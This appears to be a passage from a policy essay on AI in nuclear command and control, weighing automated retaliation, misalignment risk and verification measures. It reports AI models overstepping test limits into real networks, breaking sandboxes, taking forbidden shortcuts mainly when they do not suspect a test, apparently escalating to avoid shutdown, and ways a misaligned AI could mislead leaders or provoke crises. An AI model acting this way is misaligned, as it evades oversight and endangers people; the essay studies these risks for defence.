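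The public results don't fit the game of chicken very well either. Suppose *p* is the chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks and *q* is the chance if it holds back. A threat gives NATO a stronger reason to hold back only if it increases *p* − *q*, the amount by which holding back lowers the danger. In the first survey, automation raised respondents' estimate of *p* by about 12 points, but it also raised their estimate of the chance of a mistaken launch, which is part of *q*, by about 13. On those figures, holding back lowered the danger by no more than it would have without automation. Respondents may have been reacting to a general fear, or may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once the crisis ended.

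The experiments also leave out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that the system is on. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed this. A real adversary might doubt it, because the leader would have strong reasons to keep a secret off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even an uncertain claim could frighten an adversary, which is plausible, but they leave the effect of that uncertainty to future research.

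*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) does not recommend that any country build an automated nuclear retaliation system, but it advises governments to prepare for adversaries that might. It describes the incentive to automate as "somewhat limited" because automation did not make nuclear threats more credible to MPs. It also stresses that the Soviet system was defensive, whereas a future one could protect an invasion by deterring others from helping the victim.

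### A rule, a classifier or a language model

These arguments mostly concern automation in general, and how they apply depends heavily on the kind of software. A rule-based trigger might send a launch order if leaders had activated it, all contact with them had ceased and sensors had detected several nuclear explosions. Engineers can inspect that rule, and a government could announce it to its adversaries.

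A learned classifier could help by distinguishing a nuclear explosion from an earthquake, but an enemy could try to fool it. AI Frontiers notes that making AI systems resistant to deliberate deception has proved very difficult.

A language model would add little to guaranteed retaliation, because the conditions for launch are few and checking them doesn't require reading or writing. It might be more useful for helping surviving officers piece together fragmentary reports. According to Fox News, the analyst Samuel Bendett said AI would allegedly help Russian officials if the political leadership were incapacitated. Such help would be advice to a person, which a ban on automated launch does not cover.

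A language model would be worse still as a commitment device. The device needs a high *p*, so that the adversary believes crossing the line will bring an attack, and a low *q*, so that it believes staying behind the line will not. Language models can answer the same nuclear question differently from one run to the next, which could lower *p* and raise *q*. Developers also train many models to avoid causing harm, so a model might refuse to launch, just as a human leader might. A government could try to train that reluctance out, but its adversary would have no good way to check whether it had succeeded. The adversary might also still hope to stop the launch by feeding the model a false message.

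An erratic model would raise the risk of war for both the state that installed it and its adversary, and that risk would remain even if the adversary did everything the state asked. This is a problem for the argument that unpredictability is useful. That argument can draw on "the threat that leaves something to chance", the economist Thomas Schelling's term for deliberately raising the risk of a war that neither side wants.

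### How strong the temptation is

The desire to guarantee retaliation is the stronger motive for delegating launch decisions. The Soviet Union feared losing its leadership and had the technology for automatic launch. It considered using it more than once, but apparently never relied on it. Russia has since spent heavily on protecting people who can give the order. In 2020 Putin announced a command post built to survive a nuclear attack, according to The Moscow Times. A hardened bunker and a few authorised officers meet most of the need for guaranteed retaliation while keeping humans in control.

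A ruler with few weapons, vulnerable communications and little trust in his generals is probably the most tempted to delegate retaliation to a machine, since he might fear giving his generals launch authority more than he fears the machine. North Korea, whose 2022 law provides for an automatic strike, fits that description best.

The incentive to automate a threat looks weak in peacetime, because leaders rarely want to give up control over whether their country survives. It could grow in a crisis, when a leader might want to show resolve quickly. The Soviet proposal was meant for that situation. Both incentives are close to zero when the system is a language model.

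Podvig worries more about automation earlier in the process, when officers assess warning data and, in Russia, when leaders send the preliminary command. This command would authorise a reserve post to launch without the leadership, but it does not itself launch any weapons, so a promise limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons would arguably not cover it. A government could let a machine send the command and still say it had kept the promise.

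## Keeping nuclear weapons out of reach of misaligned AI

A classifier that mistakes sunlight on a cloud for a missile has failed at the job its designers gave it. A misaligned AI system could be very good at its job and still be dangerous, because it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. That possibility is a separate reason to exclude AI from nuclear command. The argument has four premises:

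1. Misaligned systems may exist, and developers may be unable to tell which ones they are.
2. Authority to launch nuclear weapons would give such a system the most destructive means available.
3. Excluding AI from nuclear command would deny it those means.
4. Exclusion costs little.

### Who makes the argument

Few people have set out all four premises. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines list nuclear launch authority among the things governments should never delegate to AI, but only in a one-line example. Daryl Kimball comes closer in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He cites a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they might soon automate AI research and so speed up AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". He expects self-improving AI agents to make a catastrophe more likely, and he supports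 the Rome Declaration's appeal against reckless integration. Most of his argument, though, is about hurried leaders and AI systems that sound confident when they are wrong, which would be dangers even if every AI system had exactly the aims its developers intended. Slovic and Lin set misalignment aside and argue that AI could lead to nuclear war without any ill intent.

AI safety researchers have often treated AI and nuclear war as separate dangers. Hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke instead connect the two dangers in their chapter *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They think swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon,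 partly because existing weapons of mass destruction do the same damage more cheaply, and they worry more about AI in and around nuclear forces. This supports the premise about destructive means, although their concern is not limited to misaligned AI.

### Whether misaligned systems exist

Mildly misaligned systems exist. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) concluded that no real-world harm resulted but called the incident serious.

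Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but this was false because someone had misconfigured the test setup. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, so this behaviour seems to be rare.

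The models in these cases overstepped their limits while trying to complete a task. This is very different from secretly wanting something terrible, but confusion doesn't fully explain it either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

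There is much weaker evidence for the more frightening kind of misalignment, in which a model pursues a harmful aim in many situations and its developers haven't noticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely in the models it covers. In September Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing its uncertainty after the incidents, and in November it kept that rating for Claude Mythos 5.2. In one set of tests, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

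Anthropic is assessing its own product, and outsiders have had limited means of checking the assessment. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the "low" rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the independent evaluation group METR, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment but worked only from the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

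A "low" rating would not apply to nuclear command even if it were right. The August report relies partly on the claim that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved. That claim is reasonable for a model that writes software, since engineers can usually stop it and repair the damage, but nobody can recall a missile after launch.

### Why passing a test proves less than it used to

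AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

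A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harmless unless it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic looked for signs of this effect in the model's internal processing. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a reviewing system linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

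One small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another user, peralice (2026), gave Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured the behaviour of AI agents. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

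In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen within months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models. The Chinese government therefore has much the same reason as the US government to distrust good results on safety tests.

A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can pass the same tests as a sound model. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. By the rule of thumb used earlier for missile sensors, its true rate of bad behaviour is probably below 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and its rate of bad behaviour then could be as high as 7.5%. Testers would need about 25,000 runs to bring that limit back down to 0.3%. This way of counting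 is pessimistic, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may still decide that the situation is real, and many models may behave equally well either way, though testers can't assume that they do.

A nuclear crisis makes the problem worse because models encounter nuclear crises in war games, novels and tests, and practically never in reality. If a model encountered 10,000 imaginary crises for every real one and couldn't tell them apart, it would be correct to assign any particular crisis about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. Even a perfectly rational model could therefore treat a real crisis as an exercise.

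It is unclear whether that would make the model more dangerous. A model may be unusually careful if it infers that somebody is checking its values. In Chupilkin's experiment, willingness to start a war fell sharply after a sentence about an alignment test. But a model may also be unusually careless if it infers that nobody real can get hurt, as Mythos 5 sometimes was. An official who wanted to rely on the model would have to know which inference it would make and what it would then do, and no published test of a nuclear adviser shows either.

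Developers can partly make up for weak tests by watching a model in ordinary use. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that an earlier Claude model showed its most worrying behaviour only after initial testing, when Anthropic's staff had started using it under monitoring. A model for use in a nuclear crisis could never have such a trial period, because its first real use would be the crisis. Monitoring is also becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

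### RAND's nuclear scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the American research organisation RAND, examined how much harm a misaligned system could do if it controlled nuclear weapons. The researchers started from the hypothesis that no scenario they could describe would make AI a conclusive threat to human survival, then looked for one that would. They also examined engineered pathogens and geoengineering, which here means deliberately overheating the planet.

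Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American why the researchers concluded that a nuclear war started by AI would be a cataclysm but would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population. Even if an AI system could fire all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not kill everyone directly, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Fires in the places with the most fuel would put less soot into the air than the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation.

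Vermeer also lists what an AI system would need in order to cause extinction by any method. It would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it were gone. Nuclear war would make the last condition especially hard to meet, because it would wreck power stations and factories that the system needs. A misaligned system with long-term plans would have a reason not to start one, but a system fixed on a short-term goal, such as winning the war its users were fighting, might not.

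By RAND's standard, nuclear weapons aren't the most destructive means available. The study found that geoengineering could be a true extinction threat, according to passages quoted by The Sociable, though the researchers could not see what AI would contribute to it. But heating the planet would take years and a vast industry, and people could notice and respond. Nuclear warheads already exist, and launch crews can fire some of them within minutes of an order. The premise should therefore be that launch authority would give a misaligned system the fastest ready-made means of killing a very large number of people. Governments have reason to prevent that even if they don't fear extinction.

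The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, disputes RAND's approach in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that the real danger is losing control to an AI system, which could then take as long as it liked to cause human extinction by any method. If that is right, keeping nuclear weapons away from AI matters mainly before control is lost. A system with launch authority could threaten whole countries without firing anything, and might use that threat to gain control of much else quickly. Neither account makes nuclear exclusion the main defence against extinction, because RAND thinks nuclear weapons would fall short of causing it and, on the Observatory's account, a system that had taken control would not need them.

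### What exclusion denies, and at what price

Excluding AI from the launch step denies a misaligned system the most direct route to launching nuclear weapons, provided that the exclusion is physical. A promise such as the one Biden and Xi made restrains officials, but it would not restrain a system that had ignored its developers' instructions. The models in the 2026 incidents entered real networks that nobody had meant to open to them. In the United States, launch crews provide the protection by comparing the codes by hand. The protection would be weaker in a country where software could complete the launch once it received a valid order, whatever the government had promised.

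No government wants a language model to order nuclear strikes, so promising not to let one do so requires governments to give up almost nothing and prevents little at present. The promise would matter most if governments later became more tempted to hand over that decision, for instance because models had given good advice for years and their users had stopped worrying.

Excluding AI from every step before a decision to use nuclear weapons may sacrifice more than excluding it from the decision itself, because a model might help find an innocent explanation for a false warning. Such benefits are mostly conjecture, but so is the harm from a misaligned AI adviser. Anyone who claims that the broader exclusion would sacrifice little has to show that the benefits are small.

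### Routes that bypass the launch order

The main objection to the argument is that a misaligned system wouldn't need launch authority. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018), RAND researchers warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled a weapon. A misaligned system could do this in at least three ways.

A misaligned AI could mislead the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. One of Anthropic's published model assessments includes a general form of this risk, "undermining decisions within major governments", among its risk pathways. A nuclear decision is an extreme example because the president has so little time to question what advisers report. The system's aim may be modest. The Grok model in Fitoussi's test apparently escalated just to avoid being shut down.

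This route has real limits. Many people and other sources would also influence the decision, and most models would lack information showing that their summary would reach a president. A nuclear war that also destroyed the model's own data centres would serve few aims. A slant towards escalation across many documents seems more plausible than a plan to start a war.

An AI system that processed warning data, or helped maintain the software that does, could also distort what officials see before anyone writes a summary. The best protection is a separate sensor display whose data and software no AI system has handled, like the displays that exposed the false alarms of June 1980. This safeguard costs little, and it works whether a broken component or a misaligned model produces the false picture.

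The hardest route to close is provoking a crisis between states, because an AI system could do that without any role in nuclear command. During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 acted against people outside the exercise. If a model did something similar to a rival government's military network, that government might well conclude that the United States had attacked it. The American and Chinese experts who met before the September summit had this sort of case in mind when they asked their governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with nuclear command. Rules about who launches nuclear weapons or who informs the president do not apply to a company's test of a commercial model.

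| Route | Does a person still have to act before a launch? | Does a ban on AI launch block it? | Does the wide reading cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching directly | No | Yes, if the barrier is physical | Yes |
| Misleading the people who decide | Yes | No | Yes, but a model may still write the advice |
| Corrupting warning data | Yes | No | Yes, but a person may approve the data without a second source |
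| Provoking a crisis from outside | Yes | No | No |

The objection that a ban on AI launch leaves most of the routes open is correct, but the ban still matters because it covers direct launch. That is the only route in the table that needs nobody's cooperation, and therefore the only one that a doubtful officer, like Petrov in 1983, could not stop. A president whom a model has misled can still wait. This protection is weak if the president has only six minutes, but giving a machine launch authority would remove it.

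### One layer, and how wide it should be

Keeping AI away from the launch step is necessary as long as nobody can show that a model's aims are sound, which present tests can't do. It is far from sufficient, and has to be combined with better alignment, monitoring, secure networks and leaders with enough time to question what they read. Unlike some of these measures, it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the model, because locking a model out of the launch system works equally well whether or not its aims are sound.

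Protecting against misalignment requires a wider norm than a ban on launch, and in one respect a stricter norm than preventing accidents does. Suppose a model makes random errors in 1% of its summaries. An office that checks 500 of them in peacetime will find about five errors and know it has a problem. If the model were misleading only when a nuclear strike was under discussion, the same office would find no errors. Anthropic describes a similar problem in the limitations of its August report, where it says that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The wide reading of the norm mostly requires ordinary checking, which is much better suited to accidents than to this kind of misalignment.

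A second model is also a poor safeguard against a misaligned adviser, because models with similar training might share the fault. It could be a useful extra check against accidents, but checking a misaligned adviser requires a person with sources that no model has processed.

In another respect the norm could be narrower. A simple trigger that fires when it loses contact with the capital is extremely dangerous, but it has no aims that could go wrong beyond the rule its engineers wrote. The same is nearly true of a classifier that labels infrared images. The misalignment argument gives little reason to keep such systems out of early warning, so the case for restricting them has to rest on the risk of accidents. The argument applies most strongly to general-purpose models that can plan, write persuasively and act on other computers. A norm for those models would have to cover advice and warning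 as well as launch. Rules on how companies test and release them would have to address the risk that a model provokes a crisis, because most of these models will never be used in nuclear command.

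## How the norm could be put into practice and checked

This norm would be harder to verify than a limit on missile launchers. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not to tell whether a language model helped write a president's briefing. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association says Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 long-range launchers, and he thinks rivals could check a freeze on launchers from a distance. Launchers are large and take years to build, whereas a government could delete a model's files before inspectors arrived and restore them after they left. No government would let foreign inspectors search its nuclear command network, because what they learned would help an attacker. States may therefore have "no means of verification of human control" over each other's weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a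 Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*.

### What outsiders can see

Some evidence is public, including laws, budgets and testimony. Journalists learned about the expansion of Russia's command bunker from procurement records, and the Pentagon openly asked companies for software that merges sensor data with intelligence reports. But this evidence is much better at showing that a government is adding AI than that it isn't. It is also uneven across countries, since American commanders testify in public, while analysts of China's warning system rely mostly on technical papers.

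A government could also invite a rival's officers to a training site to watch a crew compare codes and turn keys by hand. The officers would learn that the manual procedure exists, but not whether the military has another way to launch. The Soviet Union, for example, had crews in its missile fields but also had rockets that could launch the missiles without them.

Written declarations have a similar weakness, because a state can easily lie in one. A specific declaration is still more useful than a vague one, since a leaked document or a defector could prove it false.

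### Why a government might keep a promise nobody can check

Leaders have fairly strong self-interested reasons to keep the narrow promise not to let a machine decide on nuclear use. A leader who secretly broke it would risk his own country, and the machine could not deter an adversary who didn't know about it. The exception is a leader who mainly wants to guarantee retaliation after his own death, because a secret machine would do that as well as a public one.

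The wide promise is harder to sustain, because a planner who believes that AI produces better options faster has a reason to use it whether or not the rival does, and a stronger reason if the rival seems to be using it too.

Domestic law can help, because a country's own auditors and legislators can see things that foreign inspectors can't. Professional rules may matter even more. Nuclear forces already use a two-person rule, which prevents anyone from launching or detonating a weapon alone, and officers trained under it would probably notice a system that bypassed it. Reputation is the weakest of these protections, since it works only if a breach is likely to become public.

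The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, while secretly running a huge biological weapons programme. This is a reason for caution, but a secret automatic launcher mostly lacks the military advantage expected from the Soviet programme.

Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a report on a meeting of 20 specialists, concludes that the difficulty of verification should not delay agreement on core norms, such as the rule that AI must never make the final decision. That is sound advice for a promise limited to that rule, but for broader commitments it makes sense to prefer measures that a government would want even if its rivals did not adopt them.

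### Published policies and shared definitions

Two features in the November 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today* discuss how to put human control into practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The other feature covers how to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear operations, which is also the subject of a joint project by the association, a research lab at Berkeley and a European think tank. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, which describes the project, calls the specific recommendations made so far "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to try out their own proposals in tabletop exercises, but for now there is little evidence about which measures would work.

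Published national policies, which UN resolution 80/23 requested, are the simplest measure. Su and colleagues suggest that each nuclear-armed state declare its strategy for AI in nuclear forces and that the UN Security Council then endorse the commitments. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending the Biden-Xi commitment to all nuclear-armed states. A published policy changes no step in the chain by itself, but it costs little money and gives officers a rule to follow and legislators a standard to hold them to. However, an adversary can learn from a precise policy which systems use AI, and so which ones to try to deceive. A vague policy avoids this risk but achieves much less.

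France shows how much a government can safely publish about its control of nuclear weapons. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) describes a section of the French Defence Code that separates the chain responsible for securing the weapons from the chain that would carry out an order to use them. France last updated these rules substantially in 2024, in response to new threats to information systems, and it reports to parliament on the rules. It could add a passage specifying which steps must not use AI.

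According to Su and colleagues, officials from some governments without nuclear weapons have worried in private that a promise of human control could make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their doubts led the United States to drop the principle from its 2023 political declaration on military AI. A policy could answer this objection by saying explicitly that human control is no substitute for disarmament.

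Shared definitions would make the policies comparable. Su and colleagues note that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for command systems, whereas in the United States it also covers planning and decision-making. The same promise about NC3 could therefore cover less in China than in the United States. Berghofer suggests that the P5 write a glossary, starting with "fail-safe", which is hard to translate into Chinese or Russian. SIPRI researchers want governments to decide exactly how much human control they require and where AI must not be used.

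A glossary would take some diplomatic effort and would leave out the four nuclear-armed states outside the P5. It would also test whether Russia's complaint about undefined terms is sincere.

### Fail-safe reviews

Engineers call a system fail-safe if its parts can break without causing a disaster. In a nuclear fail-safe review, independent experts with access to classified information look for ways someone could use a nuclear weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has campaigned for such reviews in every nuclear-armed state.

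The United States is the only country known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. According to Berghofer, a commission completed the first in 1992, and its recommendations led the Navy to add coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s. Congress ordered a second review in the defence act for fiscal year 2022, citing new cyber, space and information threats. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reports in *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* that this review ended in 2024 and that Congress was briefed. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet been briefed, but NTI is more likely to know because it worked with Congress to set up the review.

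The findings are secret, so it is unclear how closely the second review looked at AI. That review ended before much of the Pentagon's present use of language models began. In September 2026 NTI argued that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that systems mostly behave as designed and that testers can adequately validate them.

The European Leadership Network wants repeated reviews to check whether anyone could corrupt an AI system's data or output, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. This is a better brief than the Rome Declaration's, which calls for reviews of "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI", because a reviewer who looked only for manipulation could miss an accidental mistranslation by an authorised model.

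A review can lead to changes at any stage of the chain. It costs money, requires the military to show its secrets to outsiders and may produce embarrassing findings. Reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification, which the European Leadership Network counts as an advantage. But because nothing is negotiated or verified, rivals learn at most that a review took place, which does little to reassure them. NTI has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, but none of these countries is known to have completed a comprehensive review.

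### Labels, tests and logs

Shanahan proposes marking AI-derived content, which would change how information passes from the analyst to the president. The European Leadership Network adds that leaders must be able to challenge an AI assessment's assumptions and stated confidence.

Labeling text as AI-generated is easy, but the labels may soon mean very little. If four out of five paragraphs in a briefing carry one, the president learns only that the staff use AI. It would be more useful to mark the claims that nobody has checked against their original source, and to name that source. The president could then see when two paragraphs rely on the same satellite alert. Analysts could still defeat this system, perhaps unintentionally, by rewriting a model's text in their own words.

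Testing rules would apply before a system entered service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a February meeting of more than 60 specialists, suggests a special testing regime for AI in nuclear-related systems. It would include deliberate attempts to make a model fail and trials of how well people and the model work together, which would show whether officers kept checking a model that was usually right. Su and colleagues suggest borrowing from the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses.

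The main drawback is delay, because developers release new commercial models every few months and each would need fresh tests. Nuclear staff would therefore usually be working with an old model. Pugwash recommends restricting "silent software updates", which change a system without its users noticing. A familiar model with known faults is probably safer here than a better one that nobody has tested. Rules would also have to stop staff from comparing strike options with a tool approved for maintenance.

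Logs of each question, answer and later edit would help investigators work out why a briefing was wrong. They would not help a president with six minutes to decide, and spies would want to steal them. The Federation of American Scientists also suggests ways for the military and AI developers to report incidents to each other, which could spread the lessons without publishing the logs.

Other safeguards would stop a faulty system from acting. Kimball wants AI used in early warning to have no physical connection to launch authority. Su and colleagues suggest a shutdown mechanism similar to one that AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Physical separation is more dependable because it works even if nobody notices a fault. Switching off warning software in a crisis could also leave officers unable to tell what is happening unless they had practised working without it.

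### More time, and a second person

*The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), by Nobel laureates and nuclear experts, calls on governments to allow more time for judging whether information is reliable and to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both measures apply to the leader's choice itself.

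In the United States, giving a second person a real veto would end the president's sole authority, so presidents would probably resist it. The veto would protect against one leader's panic or misplaced trust, but much less against a bad summary that both people had read.

A minimum waiting time would do little harm when no attack is under way. During an apparent attack, it could mean giving up the option of launching before incoming missiles land, which a government with vulnerable land-based missiles may refuse to do. The European Leadership Network favours "de-alerting", which means making forces physically slower to launch. This is easier to check than a rule in a manual because rivals could sometimes see it from outside, for instance if a country stored its warheads away from its missiles. But in a crisis each side might see the other returning its weapons to readiness and hurry to do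 the same.

### A confirmation channel without AI

If AI merges the data from several sensors, officers need some way to check the result that doesn't depend on the same system. Pugwash asks that decision-makers have access to "independent assessments", but no published proposal seems to describe a confirmation channel that uses no AI. A workable version might have these rules:

- The warning radars feed a separate display that runs on fixed, inspectable rules, with no learned model between the antenna and the screen.
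- The officer at the display does not see the AI system's verdict before reporting.
- The officer reports by voice to the emergency conference, and can say only that the radar sees objects, that it is working and sees nothing, or that it is not working.
- Nobody changes the display's software without a new inspection.

The military would have to pay for duplicate software and keep people trained to use it. The older software might also miss faint objects that a learned classifier would find.

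Suppose sunlight on clouds sets off an infrared satellite, and an AI system reports five missiles flying from Russia to the United States. A real missile would take 30 minutes to arrive.

| Minutes after the supposed launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The AI system reports five missiles with high confidence |
| 3 | A language model's summary cites two sources, but one is an intelligence note based on the same satellite alert |
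| 5 | The emergency conference begins |
| 10 | The radars should now be able to see real missiles; the separate display is blank |
| 11 | The officer reports that the radar is working and sees nothing |
| 27 | The president's last chance to order a launch before the missiles would land |

The president would have 16 minutes left after hearing the officer's report. Under the hypothetical figures from the earlier two-sensor example, the chance of an attack is 1% based on the satellite alarm alone, and it falls to 0.01% if radar detects nothing.

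In a crisis, the channel would help more, but it would leave more doubt about whether an attack was under way. If tension had already raised the starting probability of an attack to 1 in 100, the satellite alarm would raise it to 91%, or odds of about 10 to 1. The radar misses only 1% of real attacks, so a blank screen is about 100 times as likely without an attack as with one. Seeing a blank screen would therefore lower the odds to 1 to 10, or about 9%. That is still frightening, but a president who would have launched after the alarm alone might well wait.

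Other alarms would turn out differently:

| Cause of the alarm | What the channel shows | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test data or a faulty component in the warning computers | Nothing | Exposes the error, as direct sensor data did in 1980 |
| A real missile launched in an exercise | A real missile | May make the false alarm more convincing |
| A false report of a submarine launch near the coast | Nothing, but possibly only after ten minutes | Leaves about two minutes before the last chance to launch |
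| A real attack by low-flying cruise missiles | Possibly nothing | Wrongly reassures the president |
| A false alarm while the radar is jammed or damaged | No usable data | Settles nothing |
| An AI assessment that a rival is about to attack | Nothing to detect | None |

The last case is a serious gap because language models are most likely to be used in assessing intentions. A government could ask a few analysts to work only from original reports, but this would be hard to arrange because the "original" report an analyst receives might already be a machine translation.

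Governments would also have to decide whether the channel could block a launch. If every launch on warning required confirmation, an enemy could prevent one by destroying the radars first. A more acceptable rule might forbid launching on warning when a working radar should see the missiles but doesn't, and leave the decision open when the radar isn't working. The president could still retaliate with submarines if the attack proved real.

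An exercise could test all this cheaply. Organisers could feed false data showing an attack into the AI system without warning the officers, then count how many officers wait for the radar report.

### Exchanges between rivals

Countries can use advance notice, but not the channel, to tell a harmless missile test from an attack. The European Leadership Network proposes voluntary exchanges that would include notice of exercises involving autonomous systems, agreed procedures for reporting AI incidents, and each country's principles for human control. It bases this on the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states share military information and announce large exercises. Su and colleagues point to American-Soviet agreements of 1972 and 1989, which set rules for how forces should behave near each other instead of limiting weapons. That approach suits AI because a rival can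 see an aircraft or ship behave dangerously without knowing what software it runs.

Kimball goes further, proposing that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on their use of AI in nuclear command and their safeguards. States would have to give up more secrecy, and there is little sign that any would agree. The UN's disarmament advisory board has at least heard a briefing on confidence-building measures for AI, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026).

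Exchanges between American and Chinese experts are easier to arrange than official talks because the participants don't bind their governments. In April 2026, NTI brought together 25 experts and officials to discuss the obstacles to such a dialogue, and Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese specialist, spoke there. These meetings cost little, but they change nothing in the nuclear chain of command unless the participants can influence the officers who run it.

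Talks between governments would be more useful if the delegations discussed specific cases. Each side could explain what its officers are supposed to do when a satellite detects an apparent attack but radar does not, without revealing how its sensors work. Neither side could verify the other's answer. But a delegation that had no answer would have found a problem in its own country's procedures, and its government would have good reason to fix it whatever the other side did.
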